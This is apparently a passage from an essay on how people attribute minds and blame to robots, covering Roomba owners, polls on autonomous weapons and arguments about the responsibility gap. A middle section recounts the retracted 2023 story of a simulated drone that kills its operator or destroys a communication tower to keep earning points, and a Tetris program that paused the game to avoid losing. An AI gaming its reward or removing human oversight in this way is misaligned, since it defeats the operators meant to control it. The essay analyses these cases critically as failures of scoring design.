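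Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together. The 18 mental capacities formed two groups. "Experience" covered 11 of them, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, and "agency" covered seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Kismet scored well above zero on agency and near zero on experience. People could evidently imagine a robot that plans and communicates but feels almost nothing.

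Robovie's results look similar, with many more students attributing thought to it than emotion. The number who called it conscious falls in between, possibly because consciousness was tied almost equally to both scales in the survey, with a loading (a measure of how closely a capacity follows a scale) of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. A student who called Robovie conscious may have meant only that it was aware of its surroundings.

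The survey has limits as evidence about robots. Its scores are relative and run from 0 to 1, so a score near zero means that Kismet ranked near the bottom of the 13 characters, not that people thought it felt nothing. Experience accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8 percent. A single scale would therefore describe most characters fairly well, and the second is needed mainly for exceptions such as God and the robot.

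The description of Kismet may also have raised its agency score. Respondents read that Kismet "perceives" social signals and delivers "his own signals" in return (*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). They might have rated the same robot lower if they had read an engineer's description of it as a camera, a microphone and a set of motors running a program.

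In this survey, "agency" includes telling right from wrong and resisting one's own impulses, which are closer to personal autonomy than to operational autonomy. Someone who thinks a robot has these abilities already thinks it has much of what blame requires.

### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Gray and colleagues also asked people to imagine that two characters had each caused a person's death, and to pick the one that deserved more punishment. The answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). Squaring these correlations shows that agency accounts for about 67 percent of the variation in the answers, and experience for about 5 percent. When people chose which character it would be more painful to harm, the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency.

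These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only 13 characters. A 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.82 correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.94. Only one of the 13 characters was a robot, so the result is better evidence of how people compare adults with babies and frogs than of how they would treat a machine.

If the pattern does extend to robots, people could judge that a robot deserves punishment while also believing that nothing would hurt it. That would be odd, because punishment normally works through something the offender minds, such as pain, shame or the loss of money. Robovie had no money to lose, and although engineers could have corrected its scoring, that would have been a repair rather than a punishment, and would have helped the students less than giving them the prize.

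Some of the students' remarks suggest they saw that an agent may act without knowing enough to deserve full blame, which is also why people blame children less than adults. One student was more inclined to forgive Robovie than a person because the student didn't know how it was programmed or how accountable it was for what it did. Another compared it to a baby that breaks something without understanding what it has done.

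### Naming the vacuum cleaner

People also talk to and about robots as if they had minds, even when the robots neither speak nor look human. *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, from the US National Science Foundation, mentions a woman who said "Excuse me" after bumping into her Roomba. In *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) questioned 30 owners by telephone or e-mail, and three listed their Roombas as family members, with names and ages.

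Sung and colleagues had deliberately recruited enthusiasts from an online Roomba forum. To get a broader picture, Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed 379 owners in *Housewives or Technophiles?*, recruiting most of them through the classifieds site Craigslist.

| What owners did | Forum enthusiasts (30) | Wider survey (379) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the Roomba a name | 21 (70%) | 87 (23%) |
| Gave it a gender | 16 (53%) | 135 (36%) |
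| Thought it had a personality | 18 (60%) | 44 (12%) |

In the wider survey, owners who named their Roomba or gave it a gender were no more likely than others to say that it had a personality, which is a reason not to infer too much from a name. Of the 42 people who talked to their Roomba, 24 did not say it had a personality, and neither did 35 of the 43 who had bought it a costume. These owners may just have been having fun.

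Even the enthusiasts often understood their robots better than their words suggested. One owner of several robots called one crazy and another refined, despite knowing that they ran the same or very similar software. Most people who called their Roomba "he" also called it "it". Many saw personality in its random movement, which came from the low-cost method Jones's team had chosen for covering a floor without a map.

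People show the same mixture of attitudes toward military robots. Ackerman notes that people become emotionally involved with PackBots, which soldiers use for jobs such as bomb disposal. Julie Carpenter interviewed bomb-disposal soldiers and found that they were attached to robots they still called tools. These attitudes are compatible, because a soldier can miss a robot that kept him away from explosives without thinking that the robot cared about being destroyed.

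Attachment to a robot does not necessarily lead people to blame it either, and may make them blame it less. Of the 30 enthusiasts, 27 had changed something in their homes to suit the robot. One got rid of a living-room rug because the Roomba kept "getting frustrated" with it, and another bought a refrigerator with more space underneath. These owners spoke in the terms of the quasi-mind view, but when the robot got stuck they moved the furniture. Less devoted owners may have blamed the robot or returned it.

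### Belief, or the readiest words

Someone who says that Robovie was to blame may believe that it has a mind and chose to cheat, or may be using the easiest words for a complicated event, as people do when they say that a printer refuses to print. People who take what Dennett calls the intentional stance can likewise talk about what a machine wants without believing that it wants anything.

The accusations of lying are evidence of real belief, because a liar has to know the truth. So is the student's remark that Robovie had acted on its own. The answers about the vending machine also support this. If talk of blame were only a convenient way to describe a malfunction, students should have blamed a machine that kept someone's change just as readily. One student nearly did, beginning with "it may be responsible" and then retreating: "But then again wait. No it's a machine."

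However, the script itself introduced the word "responsible". If a student objected, it let the operator say more than once that Robovie was responsible, while the vending machine never made such a claim. The interview may also have made students more comfortable with treating a robot as a person. On the coding sheet, the responsibility scales come after 81 other items, including whether Robovie could be embarrassed, could be the student's enemy and should vote for president, and students spent an hour on such questions. The interviewers were also inconsistent in explaining the difference between "responsible" and "accountable". The sheet has separate codes for explaining it at the beginning, at the end and not at all.

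Several students' explanations don't depend on Robovie having a mind either. Some said its programming could make it act upset without being upset. One student, who would have blamed Robovie heavily, reasoned that "the mistake falls to him, and in that sense he's responsible", which attributes the error to Robovie without attributing a motive.

The robot's role may explain more than either reading. One student gave Robovie a six or a seven because "he holds in his hands my twenty dollars". Football fans blame a referee for a bad decision because it was the referee's to make. Unlike the vending machine, Robovie had the referee's job, so students could hold it more accountable without deciding whether it was conscious.

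The answers suggest that blaming a robot is weak evidence that someone thinks it can feel, since at least 14 of the 26 people who blamed Robovie did not think it had emotions. Blame is better evidence that they think the robot can make decisions. The script's claims of responsibility make it hard to tell how strongly they think so, but repeating the experiment without those lines would be an easy way to find out.

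### Whether people get off more lightly

Kahn and colleagues applied their finding from a dispute over $20 to war. According to the University of Washington, they argue that the laws of armed conflict should consider the moral accountability of robots that hurt people, as well as of the chain of command that controls them. Time magazine responded to the same finding with the worry that if robots are to blame, essentially nobody is.

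That worry depends on blame for the robot reducing blame for people, which the experiment did not test. The Florida jury in the Tesla case had to divide 100 percent of the fault, so any fault it assigned to McGee reduced Tesla's share. Kahn's students rated each party on a separate scale, so a high rating for Robovie did not require a lower one for anyone else. The coding manual has scales for Robovie, the vending machine and a person in Robovie's place, but none for whoever built or programmed the robot.

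A better test would ask people to split 100 points of blame among the robot, its operator and its maker, after telling some of them that the robot had worked alone and others that someone had been steering it. If people gave the maker fewer points when they thought the robot had worked alone, Time's worry would be justified. The machine would be absorbing blame that belongs to people, the reverse of a moral crumple zone.

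Companies could deliberately encourage people to blame robots. In the experiment, the operator told students who asked for the experimenter that there was no need for one because the robot was responsible. A shop could program a customer-service robot to say the same, and some customers would presumably argue with the robot instead of finding the manager, who could give them a refund.

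## The drone said to have killed its operator: public beliefs and weapons policy

Kahn's students had met the robot they blamed, but most people know autonomous weapons only from films and the news. In early June 2023, news sites and social media users spread a story that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation because the operator kept it from destroying targets. The Air Force said no such simulation had taken place.

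### A talk in London

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), two of the society's editors, quoted him at length in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. He described a drone in training to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to attack. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton meant this as a warning against relying too much on AI.

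On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton now said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had run no such simulation (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Full Fact found no evidence that the incident had occurred, though it could not check every simulation the Air Force and its partners might have run, or find out who devised the thought experiment.

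The Air Force later blamed "inaccurate reporting", according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023). This is only partly fair, because journalists who reported a simulation were repeating Hamilton, who was quoted as saying "We were training it in simulation". He also stood by his main point, calling the drone's behaviour "a plausible outcome" that people could foresee without running an experiment.

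### A score with something missing

Suppose a drone flies over ten missile sites and the operator vetoes attacks on three of them, perhaps because civilians are nearby. The table shows the drone's total under three scoring rules, each of which gives 10 points per site. Under the first two rules, the drone's program treats silence from the operator as permission to attack.

| What the drone does | Every site counts | Every site counts, minus 50 for killing the operator | Only sites the operator approved count |
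|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the communication tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first score leaves out the operator's life and the reasons for the vetoes, which matter far more to people than three extra missile sites. It is the same kind of mistake as scoring a cleaning agent by the dirt it collects. The 50-point penalty makes killing the operator a bad strategy, but the drone still gains as many points as before by attacking the tower. The third score works better because a drone with no operator gets no approvals and so no points. But the drone could still raise that score by reporting doubtful objects as missile sites so that the operator approves more attacks.

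The third column also shows a weakness in Hamilton's story. He said that the operator had to approve each attack. If so, killing the operator would have ended the drone's chance of scoring. The story works only if the drone could attack without approval. The simulation would also have to let the drone fire at its own operator, and stop the vetoes once it did. Under those conditions, the drone could learn the strategy through trial and error in training, even if it did not understand what an operator is.

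Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the incident could have happened as Hamilton described. Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, also doubted the story, but he said that trained programs often do surprising things, usually by "taking the directions literally" or exploiting a flaw in the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris, in which a player loses when the falling bricks pile up to the top. The program paused the game just before the last brick fell, so it never lost.

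### From points to wishes

Hamilton mentioned the points the drone earned, but he also said that the system "started realising" that the operator would sometimes call off an attack. Robinson and Bridgewater went further and wrote that the AI "decided" these refusals were interfering with its "higher mission". Their heading asked whether Skynet, the military computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was already here.

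Other outlets also alluded to the film and gave the drone a motive. In Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue*, the drone "decided it would be more efficient" to remove its operator than to wait for approval. PC Gamer corrected its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, but the article's web address still refers to an operator who wouldn't let the drone kill "everything it wanted to". One video claimed that the drone "had a mind of its own". Tuquero (2023) checked the video for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*.

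This vocabulary works reasonably well for predicting the drone's behaviour, since someone who takes the intentional stance and assumes that the drone wants points will expect it to remove whatever makes it lose points. But it is a poor guide to fixing the problem. The man in the video mentioned the points, as something the AI "knew" about, but not the people who would have had to write such a score. Someone who blames a machine's dangerous wish will see restraining the machine or never building it as the obvious remedies, but if the score is bad, someone has to rewrite it and test the result. Neither the society's correction nor the Air Force's statement addressed this confusion, because both dealt with whether the simulation had taken place.

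### What the polls asked

Most people already opposed autonomous weapons before the drone story spread. Between November 2020 and January 2021, the market research company Ipsos surveyed 20,505 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty. Ipsos told them that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike existing drones, could select and attack targets "without human intervention", and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) reports that 61 percent were opposed, 21 percent were in favour and 17 percent had no opinion.

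Opposition had risen from 56 percent in January 2017 to 61 percent in December 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019), and had since held steady. These figures are averages across countries, not a measure of world opinion. India was the only country with a majority in favour, at 56 percent, and its sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the country's population.

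Of those opposed, 66 percent (about 40 percent of everyone polled) said that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Opponents also said that the weapons would be unaccountable (53 percent), might suffer technical failures (42 percent), or would be illegal (24 percent). None of these reasons depends on a machine having wishes of its own. Someone might even oppose the weapons because a machine has no mind and cannot understand what killing is. However, Ipsos may not have offered fear of a robot uprising as an answer.

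In 2013, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked Americans to explain their views on autonomous weapons in their own words. A majority opposed the weapons. Opponents tended to cite moral principles and, in some cases, fears of a dystopian future, while most supporters wanted to protect their own forces. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) found that military personnel were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all.

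A newer survey found more mixed opinions. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a "defense system" that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating in Britain was 3.89, just below the middle of the scale. The wording probably raised its ratings, because a defence system that destroys enemy units sounds as if it will hit the right targets, whereas the Ipsos question left open whom the weapons might attack.

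Jungherr and colleagues also looked for attitudes that predict support for military AI. The strongest predictor was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with support for the six uses overall, but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous weapon.

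More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI, including a possible threat to humanity, were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear falling behind other countries that are developing it. If that is right, a frightening story about a rogue drone could increase support for military AI as easily as reduce it. But the survey measured these attitudes at the same time, so it can't show which causes which.

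### Arguments, labels and films

The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran an experiment to test how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Some respondents answered a plain question about the weapons, while others first read about a situation in which they would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that moral qualms "go away" once people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

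In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that he had asked leading questions. His scenarios gave people reasons to want the weapons but never mentioned dead civilians or malfunctions. She pointed out that without any scenario, 48 percent of his respondents were opposed and 38 percent in favour, much as she had found. She also wrote that 50 percent stayed opposed after reading the favourable information, but that figure can't describe a scenario in which opposition fell, because only 48 percent were opposed without the information.

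Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents the weapons were not more effective. He had not described them as worse than other weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to see what might change their minds. He added that most people know little about them, so their opinions will depend on how politicians and campaigners present the subject.

His experiment is good evidence that arguments for the weapons can win people over. It does not show how many would change back after hearing the arguments against, which they would also hear in a real debate.

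The name "killer robots" seems to matter less than such arguments. Carpenter found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not change when her survey used that name instead of "fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves and that campaigners are "channeling popular concern" rather than manufacturing it.

Films may have more influence than names, but this is difficult to prove. Carpenter and Young ran a survey experiment on whether science fiction affects attitudes to autonomous weapons, and summarised it for the political science site Good Authority. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more likely to oppose the weapons. The films may have caused this, or people who distrust armed machines may like films about them.

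Whether films affect policy is even harder to establish. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter noted that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and policy but rarely check it against observations. To check it, she interviewed leading campaigners and attended campaign events. This is a good way to learn how campaigners use science fiction, but it gives less direct evidence of an effect on policy, because governments make the decisions.

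### The public conscience as a legal argument

Campaigners have also used public opinion in a legal argument. Under the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, people in war are still protected by the principles of humanity and the "dictates of the public conscience" when no treaty has a specific rule. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in its report *Losing Humanity* to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Carpenter ran her 2013 survey to find out whether the public was as hostile to these weapons as the report claimed.

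The argument uses polls to establish what the public conscience requires, but the clause does not explain how to measure a conscience. Carpenter distinguishes moral beliefs from practical preferences. She argues that a scenario in which autonomous weapons save American soldiers shows when people will set their conscience aside, not what they believe is right. She compares this with torture, which most Americans continued to oppose under President George W. Bush even when pollsters described cases that favoured it.

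Horowitz thinks the line between moral and practical reasons is harder to draw, since someone who wants a weapon because it would spare civilians may have either kind of reason. He also argues that anyone who claims to speak for humanity's conscience, on either side, should have to meet a high standard. The Ipsos polls do not obviously meet it, since more than a third of respondents supported the weapons or had no opinion, and most Indian respondents supported them. The polls are better evidence that governments should take the moral objection seriously than that the weapons are already illegal.

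The campaign now relies less on the Martens clause. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement before the Geneva conference in November 2026, which ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They warned of unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability, but did not mention the clause or cite a poll. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says, without citing a survey, that "public alarm is growing". Ipsos found no growth between 2018 and early 2021, and Jungherr and colleagues asked a different question, so their results can't show a rise either.

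### Who is misleading whom

Campaigners and military officials each accuse the other of giving the public a false picture. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that some people do not trust the American military with AI, and that Hamilton's story "confirmed their worst fears" even after the correction. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who studies military AI, was glad that people like Hamilton worry about such failures, but regretted that the story had lost its context and become a science fiction fear.

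Campaigners complain more about evasion than about invented stories. In 2019 Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch dismissed commitments to discuss "normative frameworks" and more "guiding principles" in the UN talks as "diplomatic treading water". Carpenter makes a similar complaint about opinion research, citing work by Sarah Kreps, who found that polls had inflated American support for drone strikes because the questions were worded as if the strikes were legal and effective.

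Horowitz, who by 2023 directed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, gave the official answer to the drone story. He told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment "should increase confidence" in the Pentagon because it showed officials thinking about safety before running a simulation. He was right that testers should imagine such failures, but imagining a failure doesn't show that the tests would catch it. The Army had known before 2003 that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile. Scharre thought that the Pentagon too often puts up a "defensive shield" when it should be talking to worried people.

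Officials usually stress that people remain in command of these weapons, in line with Directive 3000.09 and the UN experts' draft. Some American officials, however, have also begun calling artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", which suggests something much grander than a machine under command. Researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reports that the Trump administration now uses it for artificial intelligence in general. A spokesperson for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used it in 2026 when answering questions about a contract for monitoring people.

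The new name has not replaced the older one in the rules, since the directive the spokesperson cited still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The new name could lead people to overestimate what ordinary software can do, or to trust its results too much. Carpenter's finding about "killer robots" is a reason not to assume this, though she tested a different name and studied a different question. Another part of the directive has a clearer effect, because it lets the agency's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses, whatever officials call the technology.

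### Where opinion has changed a decision

The drone story does not appear to have changed American weapons policy. The Pentagon had revised Directive 3000.09 before Hamilton spoke, and the Air Force responded to the story by denying it. Neither the Pentagon's definition nor the UN experts' includes the idea of a machine with wishes.

Polls have also had little visible effect on governments. According to Stop Killer Robots, the 2020–21 Ipsos poll found majorities against the weapons in Russia (58 percent), the United States (55 percent) and Israel (53 percent), the three main opponents of a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reported that almost three in four people in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty, but none of those governments was working for new law at the time. Two of them, Belgium and Ireland,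 were among the states that proposed opening negotiations in 2026. Public opinion may have contributed, as may the arrival of these weapons in Ukraine and years of work by diplomats. Jungherr and colleagues state that they did not study how policymakers respond to the attitudes they measured.

The best-documented case of opinion changing a decision is a protest by Google employees. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to find and track objects and people in surveillance footage. Employees protested against Google's part in the project, and the company discontinued its work on it. The employees had much more leverage than people answering a poll, because Google needed them to do the work.

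## Bombing soldiers who surrender: the argument that no one is responsible

Many of the people who told Ipsos they opposed autonomous weapons said the weapons would be unaccountable. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, had already based an argument on that worry. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. The aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender.

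In Sparrow's example, the machine bombs the soldiers with full knowledge of the situation, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. It also has reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted to frighten other soldiers, or was avenging robots that the enemy had destroyed. Sparrow adds in a footnote that the machine's program need not contain a reason in that form. An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance might describe as revenge what is really a calculation with weighted battlefield factors. If a human pilot did the same, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when a machine does it.

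### The argument step by step

1. An army fights justly only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influence the machine's choices but do not determine them.
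4. The machine is not responsible. It makes sense to hold something responsible only if one could punish it, punishment requires suffering, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering.
5. That leaves no one, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow accepts that an army could punish the commander anyway, but he thinks this would be unjust to her. Sentience matters only to the step about the machine. The steps about the programmers and the commander depend on autonomy in a strong sense, in which an agent acts on ends it has in some way chosen for itself. This is close to personal autonomy, and Sparrow holds that nobody else is responsible for what such an agent does. He places machines, children and adults on a single scale.

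| Where an agent falls on the scale | Whom Sparrow holds responsible for what it does |
|---|---|
| It has little or no autonomy in the strong sense | Whoever put it in a position to act |
| It has something like ends of its own but is not a full moral agent | No one |
| It is a full moral agent that people could punish | The agent itself |

Sparrow's example of the middle group is child soldiers. They make decisions that their commanders do not fully control, but they understand too little about their actions to deserve punishment. He expects autonomous weapons to enter this group and remain in it for the foreseeable future.

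Sparrow did not think that the weapons of 2007 had got that far, and compared them to other long-range weapons that can go astray. The V2U drone belongs in the same group, even if it picks out lorries without a person's approval, because examiners have found nothing to suggest that it has ends of its own. Sparrow's wording makes this easy to miss, since he says that autonomous weapons differ from existing ones in having "the capacity to choose their own targets". Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, quotes that phrase as an example of language that fits only moral agents. She also cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls such terms "linguistic Trojan horses" because they bring in human concepts that have no place in a computer system.

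The main weakness of the argument is the ambiguity of "choose". A V2U may choose a lorry in the sense that its program selects one object and not another, but that does not excuse its commander. The commander might be excused if the weapon chose in the way a soldier does when she disobeys an order, but no known weapon does.

### Machines that learn

Three years before Sparrow, Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that ordinary learning machines were enough to produce such a gap. He began from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally a machine's maker passes control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

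A machine that keeps learning after its sale does not fit this division. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve on average, but it could not have predicted this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. Systems that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so their designers must allow some.

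Neither the lift nor the dog has goals of its own, so Matthias's argument requires only operational autonomy and unpredictability. Sparrow denies that unpredictability is enough. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can reliably predict what it will do, he writes, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a new way to assign responsibility for them, whereas Sparrow thinks armies should not use autonomous weapons.

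Sparrow's artillery comparison seems right for the lift as well. The building's owner does not know who will have to wait or when, but the manufacturer can tell her that the lift experiments and sometimes makes mistakes. If she installs it anyway, she accepts that risk. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise such dangers properly.

### What commanders and programmers answer for

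Sparrow argues that not all autonomous weapons should be treated like artillery. Armies buy "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right target more reliably, so he finds it odd to treat such a weapon like a shell that might land anywhere. But if the weapon is more reliable, its commander has more control over the result than a gunner does, which makes it fairer to hold her responsible.

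The comparison with child soldiers may also work against him. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving weapons to people who aren't competent to use them is negligent, as is letting a learner driver take the car out alone.

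Simpson and Müller do accept that gaps in responsibility exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, no one was fully responsible for his death. But an army arms a robot and sends it out, and nobody had done that with the boys.

A defender of Sparrow could reply that Kony expected unjust killings, whereas a careful commander does not expect a well-tested aircraft to murder prisoners. The commander is more like an officer whose dependable sergeant shoots a prisoner against orders. The officer may share some responsibility, but the sergeant is the murderer, and in Sparrow's case no person has the sergeant's role. This is a good reply if the aircraft chose to kill the prisoners as a sergeant would. If its program only failed to recognise a surrender, no one committed murder, and the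 question is whether someone should have prevented an accident.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the robots in advance. For example, a defence minister might sign a statement accepting it before the first flight. This would answer Sparrow's complaint about unfairness to officers, because the minister would have agreed to be responsible. It would also give the minister a strong motive to ask about testing. But signing would more easily give him a duty to explain and make amends than make him guilty. If he had taken every reasonable care, imprisoning him for the bombing would punish him for something he did not do and could not have prevented.

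*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. A simple objection along those lines, the tool view, is that a machine only executes a program, so the people who wrote and used the program are responsible. The tool view is right that guilt cannot pass to a program, but it establishes only that people caused the bombing. People can cause a death without having been able to know that they would, so one still has to ask what they could have foreseen and controlled.

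### A tolerable number of mistakes

Simpson and Müller think the central moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. They start with the example of a bridge. A public authority decides what the bridge must withstand, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the posted limits. If someone drives a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge marked for five tonnes and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, and the money needed to make it survive such floods could do more good elsewhere, no one is to blame.

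Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For an autonomous weapon, it would specify how often the weapon may attack someone it should not, such as one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Officials would be to blame for failing to set or enforce a proper standard, engineers for failing to meet it, and commanders for using the weapon outside its approved conditions. If they all did their jobs, some non-combatants would still die and no one would be blameworthy. Simpson and Müller therefore deny Sparrow's gap but accept a narrower "blameworthiness gap", which they think any engineered system can create. Someone may still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a side effect within the permitted rate.

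Simpson and Müller argue that it can be acceptable to allow some such deaths to protect one's own soldiers. To explain why, they compare several ways of reducing a risk to 20 million people. Each person starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected in total.

| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
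| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F causes fewer deaths than E but is objectionable because it makes a million people five times more likely to die than before. G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. H would be fairer than G if it were available. Simpson and Müller argue that it isn't available with autonomous weapons, because the robots remove the risk to one side's soldiers but can only reduce the risk to the other side's civilians. They therefore require that the weapons put those civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

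Simpson and Müller think future weapons are most likely to pass where civilians are rare, such as under water or in air combat, or where targets are distinctive, such as tanks, but they do not claim to know that future weapons will generally pass. Their comparison also assumes that the war happens either way. If autonomous weapons cut the risk to civilians in each war by 30 percent but made wars 50 percent more frequent, the total risk would rise by 5 percent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). They acknowledge that making war too easy to start is a serious objection, which their two conditions do not address.

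### One error in a thousand, and one nobody expected

Suppose the aircraft in Sparrow's story has only operational autonomy, and it bombs the column because its image-recognition model fails to identify the surrender. How much of the responsibility gap remains depends on what people knew beforehand and what they could have done about it.

In one version, tests have shown that the model misses 1 surrender in 1,000. The chance of at least one wrongful attack in n surrenders is

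1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which comes to about 10 percent for 100 surrenders, 63 percent for 1,000 and more than 99 percent for 5,000. Nobody can say which column the aircraft will bomb, but over a long campaign everyone involved should expect it to bomb one.

Matthias would not accept this answer. He notes that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not rule out errors, and concludes that it does not settle who is responsible for one. He is right that the rate does not predict the particular error. But a person can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing who will suffer from it, as the gunner is. Investigators can also use the rate to ask specific questions. Did the designers tell the army the rate? Did the commander send the aircraft against a collapsing enemy army, where thousands were likely to surrender? If having an operator confirm each attack would have cut the rate to 1 in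 10,000, why did nobody require it?

If human crews missed 1 surrender in 200, they would wrongly attack 25 of 5,000 surrendering groups, compared with about five for the aircraft. If nobody could reasonably have reduced that number further, perhaps no one deserves blame for those five attacks. The army would still have a duty to explain the deaths and compensate the families.

In the other version, the designers test the model on 3,000 surrenders, covering every kind they can think of, and it makes no mistakes. Then a group of soldiers comes out wrapped in foil emergency blankets. The low sun flashes on the foil, the model classifies the flashes as gunfire, and the aircraft attacks. No test or earlier report had suggested this could happen.

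Nobody could have predicted the blankets, but even here the designers and the people who approved the aircraft could have known that some unknown failure remained possible. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 3,000 tests without an error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 in 1,000. The tests therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the aircraft misses no more than about 1 surrender in 1,000. They cannot show that it is much more reliable than the aircraft in the first version. The people who approved it are answerable for deciding that 3,000 tests were enough. After the bombing, the failure is foreseeable, so anyone who sends out the same software again is taking a known risk.

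An error that nobody foresaw may also have been foreseeable, as Uber's failure to allow for jaywalkers was. If a weapon keeps learning after its approval, its test results may become useless because its program has changed. But somebody has to decide to let it learn in the field. Matthias argues that a lift must learn while in use to cope with changing traffic. An army could instead collect the data, train a new version at home and test that before using it.

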